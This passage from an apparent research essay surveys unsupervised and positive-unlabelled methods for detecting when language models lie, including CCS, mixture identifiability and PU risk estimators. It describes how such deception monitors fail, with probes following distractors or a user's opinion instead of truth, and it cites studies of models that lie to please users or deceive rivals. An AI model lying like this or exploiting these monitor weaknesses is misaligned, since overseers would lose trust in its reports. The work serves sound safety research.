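Clustering remains possible, because it does not try to estimate the error. It divides the answers by some geometric rule and hopes that the groups match the classes. Lu and colleagues object that this needs each cluster to correspond to exactly one class, which they think rarely happens in practice. (Their own way out is to use two unlabelled collections with different, known class shares.)

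### Contrast pairs and arbitrary features

Contrast pairs supply some of the missing knowledge, and CCS was built on the hope that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies that loss perfectly.

The proof of their Theorem 1 takes a few lines. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" version the probability *h*(*q*) and the "No" version 1 − *h*(*q*). The two terms of the loss are then

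$$\left[h - \left(1 - (1-h)\right)\right]^2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

the second because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. No probe can have a loss below zero, so this one is optimal. Its answer to the question is simply *h*(*q*).

For instance, let *h* be 1 when a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1. These probabilities are wrong, but the probe's loss is as low as that of a probe that tracks truth.

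Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Theorem 2 extends the result to any probe. For any feature, a probe can be changed to follow that feature without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the feature, both probabilities in the pair are replaced by one minus themselves. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues had to make the confidence term symmetric, since the original version rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Theorem 2 allows each pair to be flipped separately, whereas exchanging the names of the two classes flips every pair at once.

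These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, and the model may not encode the parity of a question's word count in a form that a weighted sum could use. This restriction is weaker on small datasets, because a weighted sum can generally fit any pattern of answers to the training pairs if an activation contains more numbers than there are pairs. But a probe fitted this way would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern on new questions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what CCS learns in practice.

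Farquhar and colleagues tested it on three models: T5-11B, Chinchilla-70B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They compared CCS with contrast-pair PCA and with k-means, a standard clustering method. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. Many CCS runs also sorted by the extra word, with 100% accuracy, but others did not, even though the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

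In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers repeated the opinion in several sentences for T5-FLAN-XXL. In a third version, the prompt only described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave her wrong answers, but PCA and k-means stayed accurate.

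Even with the random words, PCA and k-means found the right answers when Chinchilla had to classify topics, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the distractions throughout. It is also unclear whether the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end. However, a probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the truth even when the unsupervised methods found something else.

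The best defence of these methods is that truth may be the most prominent feature in ordinary data, where no distracting word such as "Banana" has been added to the prompts. This is a reasonable explanation for CCS's success on its original datasets, and the theorems do not contradict it. But Farquhar and colleagues also tested Chinchilla's activations on TruthfulQA without adding a distraction. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and better when the prompt began with an instruction to read each question literally. Whether truth is prominent therefore seems to depend on details such as the prompt's wording, and someone without labels cannot check whether it is.

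Lie detection is probably harder than the cases in these experiments. A model that lies to please a user is likely to represent what the user believes, and those beliefs also satisfy the rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right. Collin Burns, the lead designer of CCS, suggested that a model contains only a few features of this kind, so a person could inspect them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

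### Assuming the shape of each class

Under stronger assumptions, a single collection can be enough to separate the two classes, though not to tell which is which. The oldest approach assumes that each class's distribution comes from a known family. A 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins, restated in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023), shows that a mixture of distributions from such a family determines its components exactly when the family's members are linearly independent, meaning that no finite sum of different members with nonzero weights equals zero. Gaussian distributions (bell curves) meet this condition. If the company's lies formed one Gaussian cloud of activations and its honest answers another, enough answers would reveal both clouds and π.

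The estimate can be badly wrong even when the curves differ only slightly from the assumed shape. In *Inference for mixtures of symmetric distributions*, Hunter, Wang and Hettmansperger (2007) simulated a mixture of two curves with sharper peaks and heavier tails than a bell curve, centred at −1 and 1, with 30% of the data in the first. Fitting two bell curves to these data gave centres of −5.48 and 0.33, and put the share of the first class at 0.6%. If the first class were a model's lies, a company relying on this fit would wrongly conclude that the model hardly ever lies.

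Hunter and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that both classes have the same symmetric shape and differ only in position. They prove that the mixture then has only one solution unless the share of a class is 0, ½ or 1. On the simulated data, their method gave centres of −1.04 and 0.97 and a share of 33%. When the share is one half, more than one solution can fit. Suppose a quarter of the data sit at each of the points 0, 2, 4 and 6. One class could occupy 0 and 2 and the other 4 and 6, or one could occupy 0 and 4 and the other 2 and 6. In both cases the two classes have the same symmetric shape. This exception matters because researchers who build sets of true and false statements usually balance them, and contrast pairs are balanced by construction. The method also works on a single number per answer, so researchers must first choose a direction in the activations.

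Neither assumption about shape looks safe for activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations from their anti-capitalist experiment, they saw four clusters, which reflected both the correct choice and whether the text was about a company. Aragam and colleagues show that when a class can have several parts, the same data can fit more than one pair of classes. If each class can have any shape whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, a mixture of three bell curves can be split into two classes in three different ways, even if the centres are far apart. For example, if the three curves are honest answers, blatant lies and subtle lies, we could recover all three from the data without learning that the last two belong together.

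Aragam and colleagues resolve this by merging the parts that are close together, and prove that this recovers the right classes if the classes are far enough apart. For lies, this means different lies would have to resemble each other more than they resemble honest answers, and I see no strong reason to expect that.

 A lie about chess may well be closer to an honest answer about chess than to a lie about someone's birthday.

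### Three independent views

A different assumption leaves the shape of each class's score distribution open but requires three measurements, or views, of each answer that are independent within each class. Among lies, for example, a high score on one view would not help predict the scores on the others. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) proved in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that three such views determine the class shares and the distribution of every view in each class, but not which class is which. For two classes, the only other requirement is that each view's distribution differs between the classes. With only two views, a continuous range of solutions remains.

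A standard calculation shows how this works for two classes. Let *d*ⱼ be the average score of view *j* on lies minus its average on honest statements. If the views are independent within each class, the covariance of views *j* and *k* is

$$C_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_j d_k.$$

Let *T* be the average product of all three scores after subtracting each view's mean. It equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃, and the unknown differences cancel in the ratio

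$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The company can measure everything on the left without labels. If three detectors each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio on its collection would be about 47, which fits only π = 2% or π = 98%. The covariances then give the size of each *d*ⱼ. Steinhardt and Liang use the same kind of reasoning to estimate a classifier's error on unlabelled data.

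It is hard to find three views of a language model's answer that meet the condition. Different layers don't meet it, because the model computes each layer from the one before. Different methods applied to the same activations are not independent either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. A probe, a second model that reads only the text, and a check against the logs of the model's tools would be better, but the same lies would probably be easy or hard for all three to detect.

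Dependence can produce a confident but wrong result. Suppose the model never lies but hedges in 5% of its answers, and all three detectors tend to flag hedging. If hedging is all their scores have in common, the calculation will give a lie rate of 5%. It finds whatever hidden division of the answers explains the agreement between the detectors, and in the experiments with Alice that could easily have been Alice's opinion.

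Steinhardt and Liang recognise that subclasses cause this problem, and show that it is enough for the views to be independent within each subclass. The views must then be detailed enough to tell the subclasses apart, and someone must know which subclasses belong to which class. In the company's case, someone would need to know that the "hedging" group is honest.

Repeated observations can take the place of separate views. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) considers data that arrive in groups, where every member of a group is drawn independently from the same unknown class. With *m* classes, groups of 2*m* − 1 are always large enough to identify the classes, whatever their distributions, and groups of 2*m* − 2 sometimes are not. Two classes therefore need groups of three in general. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric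 Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) reports that pairs suffice if the classes are jointly irreducible, which for two classes means that neither distribution is a mixture that includes the other.

If the company formed groups by sampling three answers to each question, the answers in a group would resemble each other mainly because they answer the same question. Each question would then act as its own class, and the required group size would grow with the number of questions. Sessions would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions if the model lied throughout some and never in others, and both kinds covered the same range of topics.

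### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of this assumes that there are two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that there are at least three, because a model may have no information for or against a statement. They tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They invented names for some statements so that no model could have learned about them, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Statements with invented names make up about 24% of those about cities.

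Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements with invented names as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure that let the probes abstain. A probe trained on all three classes did much better, and the directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites. These results count against the common picture of truth and falsehood as opposite ends of a single direction. The evidence is limited, however, because the probes were trained with labels and the invented names may not resemble ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge.

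A third class makes the earlier problems worse. There are three ways to divide three components into two sets, as with Aragam and colleagues' bell curves. Groups of three observations may no longer be large enough, and Vandermeulen and Scott's guarantee now requires groups of five. Yes-or-no views also become less informative. Allman and colleagues prove that five such views are enough for three classes, apart from exceptional cases, and describe an older example in which four are not.

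Contrast pairs have a more direct problem, because neither "Yes" nor "No" is known to be true as an answer to whether Staakess is in Marbate. A probability of 0.5 for both versions would correctly reflect the model's ignorance, but the CCS confidence term penalises that output. Training therefore pushes the probe to favour one answer even on questions where the model has no answer.

The same gap exists between lies and honest statements. When the model has no belief about something, a confident guess about it is neither a lie nor an honest report of a belief. The company's collection would contain such guesses as well as lies and sincere answers, and there could easily be more than 200 guesses. A detector that sorts the collection into two groups has to put the guesses in one of them.

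## What two unlabelled collections and contrast pairs add

A second unlabelled collection can take the place of labels if it contains a different share of lies. Lu and colleagues proved that a detector's error can be determined from two such collections, but not from one. Suppose the company has one collection in which 50% of the answers are lies and another in which 30% are. It knows both percentages, but not which answers are lies. The theorem also requires that the lies look the same in both collections, and that the honest answers do too, so that only the proportions differ.

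### Two collections with known shares

Say a detector flags 42.5% of the first collection and 27.5% of the second. With *r* for recall and *q* for the false-positive rate,

$$0.5\,r + 0.5\,q = 0.425, \qquad 0.3\,r + 0.7\,q = 0.275.$$

The only solution is a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so the company has measured its detector without marking any answers. In a deployment where 10% of the answers are lies, the detector would misclassify 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% of them.

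Theorem 4 of Lu and colleagues turns this into a formula that works for any detector and any loss, so a learner can use it for training as well as testing. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the shares of lies in the two collections, with θ₁ the larger, and π for the share of lies where the detector will run. The risk is then

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_1\left[a\,\ell(g(x)) + b\,\ell(-g(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_2\left[c\,\ell(-g(x)) + d\,\ell(g(x))\right],$$

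where 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂ average over the two collections and

$$a = \frac{(1-\theta_2)\pi}{\theta_1-\theta_2},\quad b = -\frac{\theta_2(1-\pi)}{\theta_1-\theta_2},\quad c = \frac{\theta_1(1-\pi)}{\theta_1-\theta_2},\quad d = -\frac{(1-\theta_1)\pi}{\theta_1-\theta_2}.$$

The proof splits the right-hand side into averages over lies and averages over honest answers. Two terms don't belong in the risk because they penalise correct decisions, namely flagging a lie and passing an honest answer. The four coefficients cancel these terms and give the remaining ones the weights π and 1 − π. For shares of 0.5 and 0.3 and a target of 0.1, the coefficients are 0.35, −1.35, 2.25 and −0.25. For the detector above, they give −37.25% from the first collection and 43.75% from the second, which again adds up to 6.5%. If the first collection contains only known lies and the second is an ordinary sample of the model's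 output, the formula becomes a standard one in PU learning.

All four coefficients have the gap between the shares as their denominator, so they grow without limit as the shares approach each other. With shares of 50% and 49%, they are 5.1, −44.1, 45 and −5, and the estimated error becomes a small difference between large numbers. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate of the second collection shifts the estimate by 2.5 points when the shares are 50% and 30%, but by 50 points when they are 50% and 49%. In a sample of 10,000 answers, chance typically moves a flag rate near one half by about half a point. When the shares are equal, the second collection only adds more data of the same kind as the first, so the impossibility result applies again.

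The method works well on images when the gap between the shares is wide. Lu and colleagues trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The error was 2.3% with shares of 90% and 10%, 3.0% with 80% and 20%, and 4.2% with 70% and 30%. When they gave the method shares that were off by up to a fifth of their true values, the error on digits changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. They conclude that the method is safe to use when the shares are uncertain.

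That conclusion probably doesn't extend to rare lies. With the loss they used, training depends on the shares only through the relative weights of the two collections, which are proportional to

$$\theta_2 + \pi - 2\theta_2\pi \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_1 + \pi - 2\theta_1\pi.$$

If π is one half, both expressions equal one half whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are, so errors in the shares cannot affect the training. Even digits made up 49% of the images, which is close to one half. At π = 2%, true shares of 0.5 and 0.3 give weights in the ratio 0.62 to 1. If the company believed the shares were 0.4 and 0.36, each off by a fifth, the ratio would be 0.90 to 1, and the detector would balance missed lies against false alarms differently.

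Ranking the answers requires less knowledge than choosing a threshold. Let *L* be the ratio *p*₊(*x*)/*p*₋(*x*), which is high for answers typical of lies. An answer is more common in the first collection than in the second by a factor of

$$\frac{\theta_1 L + 1 - \theta_1}{\theta_2 L + 1 - \theta_2},$$

which rises with *L* whenever θ₁ is larger than θ₂. A classifier that learns to tell the two collections apart therefore ranks lies above honest answers in the best possible order, and the company needs to know only which collection contains more lies.

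Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, build a full method that requires knowing only which collection has more positives. They label everything in that collection "positive" and everything in the other "negative", and train a network briefly on these crude labels. They keep the examples whose crude labels the network predicts most confidently, use them to estimate the share of positives in each collection, and then train the final classifier with those estimates. The standard version of the estimate assumes irreducibility in both directions, so the method replaces known shares with an assumption about the classes.

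Training on the rewritten risk can also cause overfitting. Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, point out that the risk's negative terms can push its estimate below zero during training, which no real error can do, and that the network then overfits, or fits accidents of the sample. They instead train the network to predict which collection each example came from, then convert that prediction into a probability of being positive. This method also works with more than two collections, but it still needs the shares.

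For lie detection, the harder requirement is that lies look the same in both collections and that honest answers do too. The company could easily collect answers given under pressure and answers given without it, and the first collection would probably contain more lies. But pressure also changes the honest answers, so the theorem's formula would give a wrong error rate, with no sign that it was wrong.

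### What contrast pairs supply instead

Contrast pairs also produce two unlabelled collections, the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions. The claim is what a "Yes" affirms. In "Are cats mammals?", it is that cats are mammals. If a share θ of the claims are correct, a share θ of the "Yes" versions and a share 1 − θ of the "No" versions are true. The theorem applies only if these shares differ. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half of the claims were correct, which makes the two shares equal and the coefficients infinite.

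The two collections also fail the other requirement, because the true statements in one end in "Yes" and those in the other end in "No". CCS and contrast-pair PCA subtract each collection's mean, which removes the effect of the last word but also any difference in averages caused by the share of true statements. The benefit of contrast pairs must therefore come from the pairing, which matches two statements with the same content and opposite truth values.

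A simple additive model makes it possible to calculate how much truth remains after the averages are gone. (The calculation is a deduction from the model, not a published theorem.) Let *m*ᵢ be the content of question *i*, let *u*⁺ and *u*⁻ be the effects of the words "Yes" and "No", and let *v* be the difference between a true statement and a false one. Set *t*ᵢ to 1 if the claim is correct and to −1 if it is not. Then

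$$\phi(x_i^+) = m_i + u^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}t_i v, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = m_i + u^- - \tfrac{1}{2}t_i v.$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the content and leaves *u*⁺ − *u*⁻ + *t*ᵢ*v*. The average of *t*ᵢ is 2θ − 1, so after mean subtraction the difference is

$$\left(t_i - (2\theta - 1)\right)v,$$

which is 2(1 − θ)*v* for a correct claim and −2θ*v* for an incorrect one. The variance of this truth signal is

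$$\theta\,[2(1-\theta)]^2|v|^2 + (1-\theta)\,[2\theta]^2|v|^2 = 4\theta(1-\theta)\,|v|^2.$$

The signal's variance is greatest when half of the claims are correct. It falls to 36% of that maximum at θ = 0.9, to 4% at θ = 0.99, and to zero at θ = 0 or 1. PCA picks the direction with the most variance, so at θ = 0.99 it would pick another feature over truth if that feature shifted the pair differences in a balanced way and by more than a fifth as much as truth does. If the company asked whether each of its 10,000 answers was honest, 98% of the claims would be correct and the variance would be about 8% of its maximum.

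At θ = 1, every true statement ends in "Yes" and every false one in "No", so truth cannot be separated from the last word. Correct labels would not solve this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. With an ally, the model gives the true answer, so a truth probe trained only on those trials has the same labels as a probe for the model's answer. On trials with a rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. The reversal is not inevitable, since two runs with the same base model and task, but different step and batch sizes, gave 0.056 and 0.815. The labels fit both features equally well, so which one the probe followed depended on details of the training.

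Negating a random half of the claims would restore the balance, since half would then be correct whatever θ was. But if nearly all the original claims are correct, nearly all the negated ones will be incorrect, so truth will almost coincide with the absence of the word "not". Subtracting separate averages for negated and ordinary claims would remove both the effect of "not" and most of the truth signal.

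### Training sets with few errors, or nothing else

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest test of these predictions. It compares CCS and PCA with several other ways of getting a pretrained Llama model to judge statements without labels for the task. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly puts the model's own earlier judgements into its prompt as examples. Another, the easy-to-hard probe, learns from labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it will carry over to harder material. Canavan and colleagues gave the label-free probes an advantage by choosing the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary maths problems and using labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

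Earlier results looked better partly because the data were easier. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a previous post from the same group, used training sets that were roughly balanced, had no feature more salient than truth, and contained only claims with an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time.

To study balance, they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, using solutions that language models had written to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested whether a probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. They expected imbalance to do harm because giving the two groups the same average makes it hard for a probe to answer "no" to most questions, as Canavan and colleagues explain in a post about the work.

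When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data, as the variance formula predicts. But when all of them were incorrect, both did about as well as on balanced data or better. The formula cannot explain this difference because it gives the same value for θ and 1 − θ. It also predicts zero signal when every claim is incorrect, so the probes must have found something useful that the additive model leaves out.

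A plausible explanation is the gap between what is true and what the language model takes to be true. The additive model gives every incorrect claim the same *t*ᵢ, but activations reflect the language model's own judgement, and an 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer without working through the problem will accept many wrong solutions. Suppose it accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 30% of the incorrect ones (invented figures). Judged by what the language model accepts, an all-correct training set then has θ = 0.95 and 19% of the maximum variance, while an all-incorrect set has θ = 0.3 and 84%. A probe trained on the all-incorrect set could learn to separate solutions that look right to the language model from those that look wrong, which would also help it rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could check whether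 the probe's scores within the all-incorrect set follow the language model's confidence.

The second imbalance experiment is some evidence that the asymmetry doesn't come from the answer words, as it might if training sets in which "No" is always the true answer happened to be harmless. Canavan and colleagues asked whether sequences of ten computer commands were suspicious. Each sequence was either safe or part of an attempt to download and run a dummy malware file. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The true answer for a safe sequence is "No", so "No" was always true in the 100% safe set, and performance with that set was poor. This fits better with the idea that bad examples vary more than good ones, but the comparison is loose because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

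On the 99% and 100% safe training sets, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which does not use the training set, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS on the smaller model could reach 0.75 when the set was balanced. Performance was already low at 50% safe, so imbalance was only part of the problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues attribute the low performance to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that follows length learns nothing about malice.

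Even these AUROCs may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a detector could gain some accuracy by recognising the author. The company faces the harmful side of the asymmetry, because most of its answers are honest, just as most commands are safe. Canavan and colleagues suggest balancing the training set using rough labels from the model itself, but warn that these labels might reflect a salient feature instead of the truth.

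### Features stronger than truth, and claims without an answer

Balanced data don't protect a probe from a feature that varies more than truth does. Canavan and colleagues showed the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem and added a feature to the prompt that favoured one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. This ordering makes sense if the professor's opinion produces a large difference within pairs and tense a small one, though Canavan and colleagues did not measure these differences directly. They tested added features only on balanced maths data, but the variance formula suggests that a feature as mild as punctuation could do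 much more damage at θ = 0.99.

Asking for the right concept did not help much. Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of short political statements, but every method except the ensembles of PCA probes agreed more with a statement's political leaning than with its correctness. They also asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. The answers from all methods except bootstrapped prompting, this time including the PCA ensembles, matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. On the problems with the professor's opinion, they tried cluster normalisation, which subtracts separate averages for groups of similar pairs, but it brought no appreciable gain.

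The last condition they removed was that every claim has an answer. They mixed maths solutions with political opinions such as the view that gun ownership is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, between those of correct and incorrect solutions. To measure this, they drew scores equally from the two sources and calculated how much of the total variance came from within the maths scores:

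$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where *G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores and μ for their averages. The value is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the average maths score. With equal averages and half the spread, political scores would give 80%.

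Every method that used no labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the averages are equal, a value below 60% means the political scores are spread more than four-fifths as widely as the maths scores. In the additive model, a claim that is neither true nor false has *t*ᵢ = 0 and lands halfway between correct and incorrect claims, as it should. The real failures had other causes. CCS learned to tell maths from politics, a difference that Canavan and colleagues admit is unrealistically large in their data. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A company that used it to look for falsehoods would get confident verdicts on its model's opinions, and the scores would not distinguish them from verdicts on arithmetic.

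## Training a detector from labelled examples of one class

With a few confirmed lies, the company can tell which side of a detector means "lie", which it cannot learn from CCS. If the confirmed lies are a fair sample of all lies, it can also learn to rank its answers by how likely they are to be lies, without any labelled honest statements. If it also knows π, it can estimate a detector's error and train the detector to reduce it.

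### Treating every unlabelled answer as honest

In the simplest method, the company trains an ordinary classifier to separate the auditor's 50 confirmed lies from the other 9,950 answers, which include 150 lies wrongly labelled as honest. Elkan and Noto proved that under SCAR these wrong labels do not change how the classifier ranks the answers, and that dividing its probabilities by a constant corrects them.

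The proof is short. The classifier estimates the probability that an answer with features *x* carries a label. Only lies carry labels, so

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = P(\text{lie} \mid x)\; P(\text{labelled} \mid \text{lie}, x).$$

Under SCAR every lie has the same chance of a label, so the last factor is the label frequency *c* whatever *x* is. Therefore

$$P(\text{lie} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{labelled} \mid x)}{c}.$$

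Suppose 100 of the answers look alike to the classifier and 60 of them are lies. If *c* is 25%, the auditor will have confirmed about 15 of the 60 lies, so a well-trained classifier scores each of the 100 answers at 15%. Dividing that score by 25% gives 60%, the correct probability that the answer is a lie.

Dividing every score by *c* doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same, and a company that only has time to check its 200 most suspicious answers doesn't need to know *c*. But no uncorrected score can exceed *c*, here 25%, so a company that flags scores above 0.5 without correcting them will flag nothing. An answer is more likely a lie than not when its uncorrected score is above 0.5*c*, here 12.5%. Setting this threshold requires *c* or, equivalently, π, which is hard to estimate.

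For lies produced in a laboratory, the correction takes a different form. If a classifier learns to separate *n*₊ laboratory lies from *n* ordinary answers and gives an answer the score *s*, the mixture formula implies

$$P(\text{lie} \mid x) = \pi\,\frac{n}{n_+}\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The detector still ranks answers by how likely they are to be lies, but the usual threshold of 0.5 now errs in the opposite direction and flags too many. With 1,000 laboratory lies, 10,000 ordinary answers and π at 2%, an answer that scores 0.5 has only a 20% chance of being a lie. This also assumes that the laboratory lies are typical of the model's lies.

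Elkan and Noto tested their method on protein records. They used 2,453 records from a specialised database as positives and 4,906 unlabelled records, of which 348 also belonged in the database. The corrected classifier had an AUROC of 0.9895, against 0.9912 for one trained on complete labels. A second version counts each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative. In the group of 100 answers above, for example, 45 of the 85 unconfirmed answers are lies, so each unconfirmed answer would count as 53% of a lie. On the protein records, this version reached 0.9899. The missing labels lowered the AUROC very little, although these classes were unusually easy to separate.

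Both versions need scores that are accurate probabilities. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, usually comes close, but many other classifiers need recalibrating first.

### Replacing the average over honest answers

A more direct approach is to estimate the detector's risk, with the score *g*(*x*) and the loss ℓ as before, and minimise that. The company has no labelled examples for the part of the risk that averages over honest statements. But the mixture formula says that honest answers are what remains of the collection after removing the lies:

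$$(1-\pi)\,p_-(x) = p(x) - \pi\,p_+(x).$$

Averaging the penalty for false alarms over both sides gives the missing part, and the full risk becomes

$$R(g) = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(x))] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(-g(x))] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-g(x))].$$

The second term treats every answer in the collection as honest, and the third cancels the penalty this wrongly adds for the lies among them. Statisticians call the sample version of this formula the unbiased PU risk, because on average it equals the true risk when π is correct and SCAR holds.

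In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the version that counts mistakes. If a detector has recall *r* and flags a share *f* of the collection, its error is

$$R = 2\pi(1-r) + f - \pi.$$

The detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of the company's answers, so the formula gives an error rate of 0.04 × 20% + 6.5% − 2% = 5.3%. A direct count gives the same rate, since the detector misses 40 lies and raises 490 false alarms in 10,000 answers.

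Training requires replacing the count of mistakes with a smoother loss. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that their formula is correct only for symmetric losses, for which ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) is constant. With the popular hinge loss, the formula gains an extra penalty that grows with π. When they separated handwritten digits with 90% positives, a classifier trained with the hinge loss labelled nearly every example positive and had an error of about 10%. With a symmetric loss, the error was between 1.4% and 8.9%, depending on the digits. A detector trained on known lies, which are rare, would suffer less from this problem than one trained on known honest statements, which make up 98% of the company's collection.

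Symmetric losses are harder to minimise, because training can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoids this by using different losses for the labelled and unlabelled examples. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the risk simplifies to

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(-g(x))] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[g(x)].$$

For a linear probe this function has no false minima. Training pushes scores down across the collection and up on the labelled lies.

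### How the estimated error falls below zero

Like the risk for two unlabelled collections, this estimated risk can fall below zero during training. A flexible model can memorise the labelled lies, which raises its scores on them without raising its scores on similar unlabelled answers. The estimated risk can then fall without limit.

Suppose the 50 labelled lies come from a separate sample, so the collection still contains all 200 of its lies. A detector that memorises the labelled lies flags all 50 and nothing in the collection, so the error formula gives 0 + 0 − 2% = −2%. A perfect detector scores 0%, so training would select the memorising detector, even though it has learned nothing about lies in general.

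Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, repair this by putting a floor under the part that stands in for the honest answers:

$$\tilde R(g) = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(x))] + \max\left\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(-g(x))] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-g(x))]\right\}.$$

The averages here are over the samples. With π at 2% and a loss that counts mistakes, the two estimates compare as follows:

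| Detector | Labelled lies flagged | Collection flagged | Unbiased estimate | Non-negative estimate | Error on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 80% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Memorises the labelled lies | 100% | 0% | −2% | 0% | 2% |
| Perfect | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The floor removes the reward for memorising, but a detector that memorises the training data still scores as well as a perfect one. The training procedure therefore also adjusts the model whenever the part of the estimate for honest answers falls too low on a small batch of data, so as to raise that part again. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed detector with some false alarms, this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

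In one experiment, a small neural network learned to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. With the unbiased risk estimate, the training risk fell below zero while test performance got worse. The non-negative estimate prevented this, and the network outperformed one trained on 100 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives. The non-negative estimate also worked with larger networks on four benchmarks. Positives made up 40% to 50% of every dataset, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare classes. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) tries to adapt both estimates to imbalanced classes.

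Kiryo and colleagues note that linear models usually don't overfit the unbiased risk and need no correction, but this may not hold for a linear probe on a large language model. Their linear example had 784 inputs and 100 labelled positives, whereas a probe may have several thousand inputs and only 50 labelled lies, few enough for it to memorise. A company could check for this by holding back some labelled lies and comparing their scores with those of the lies used in training.

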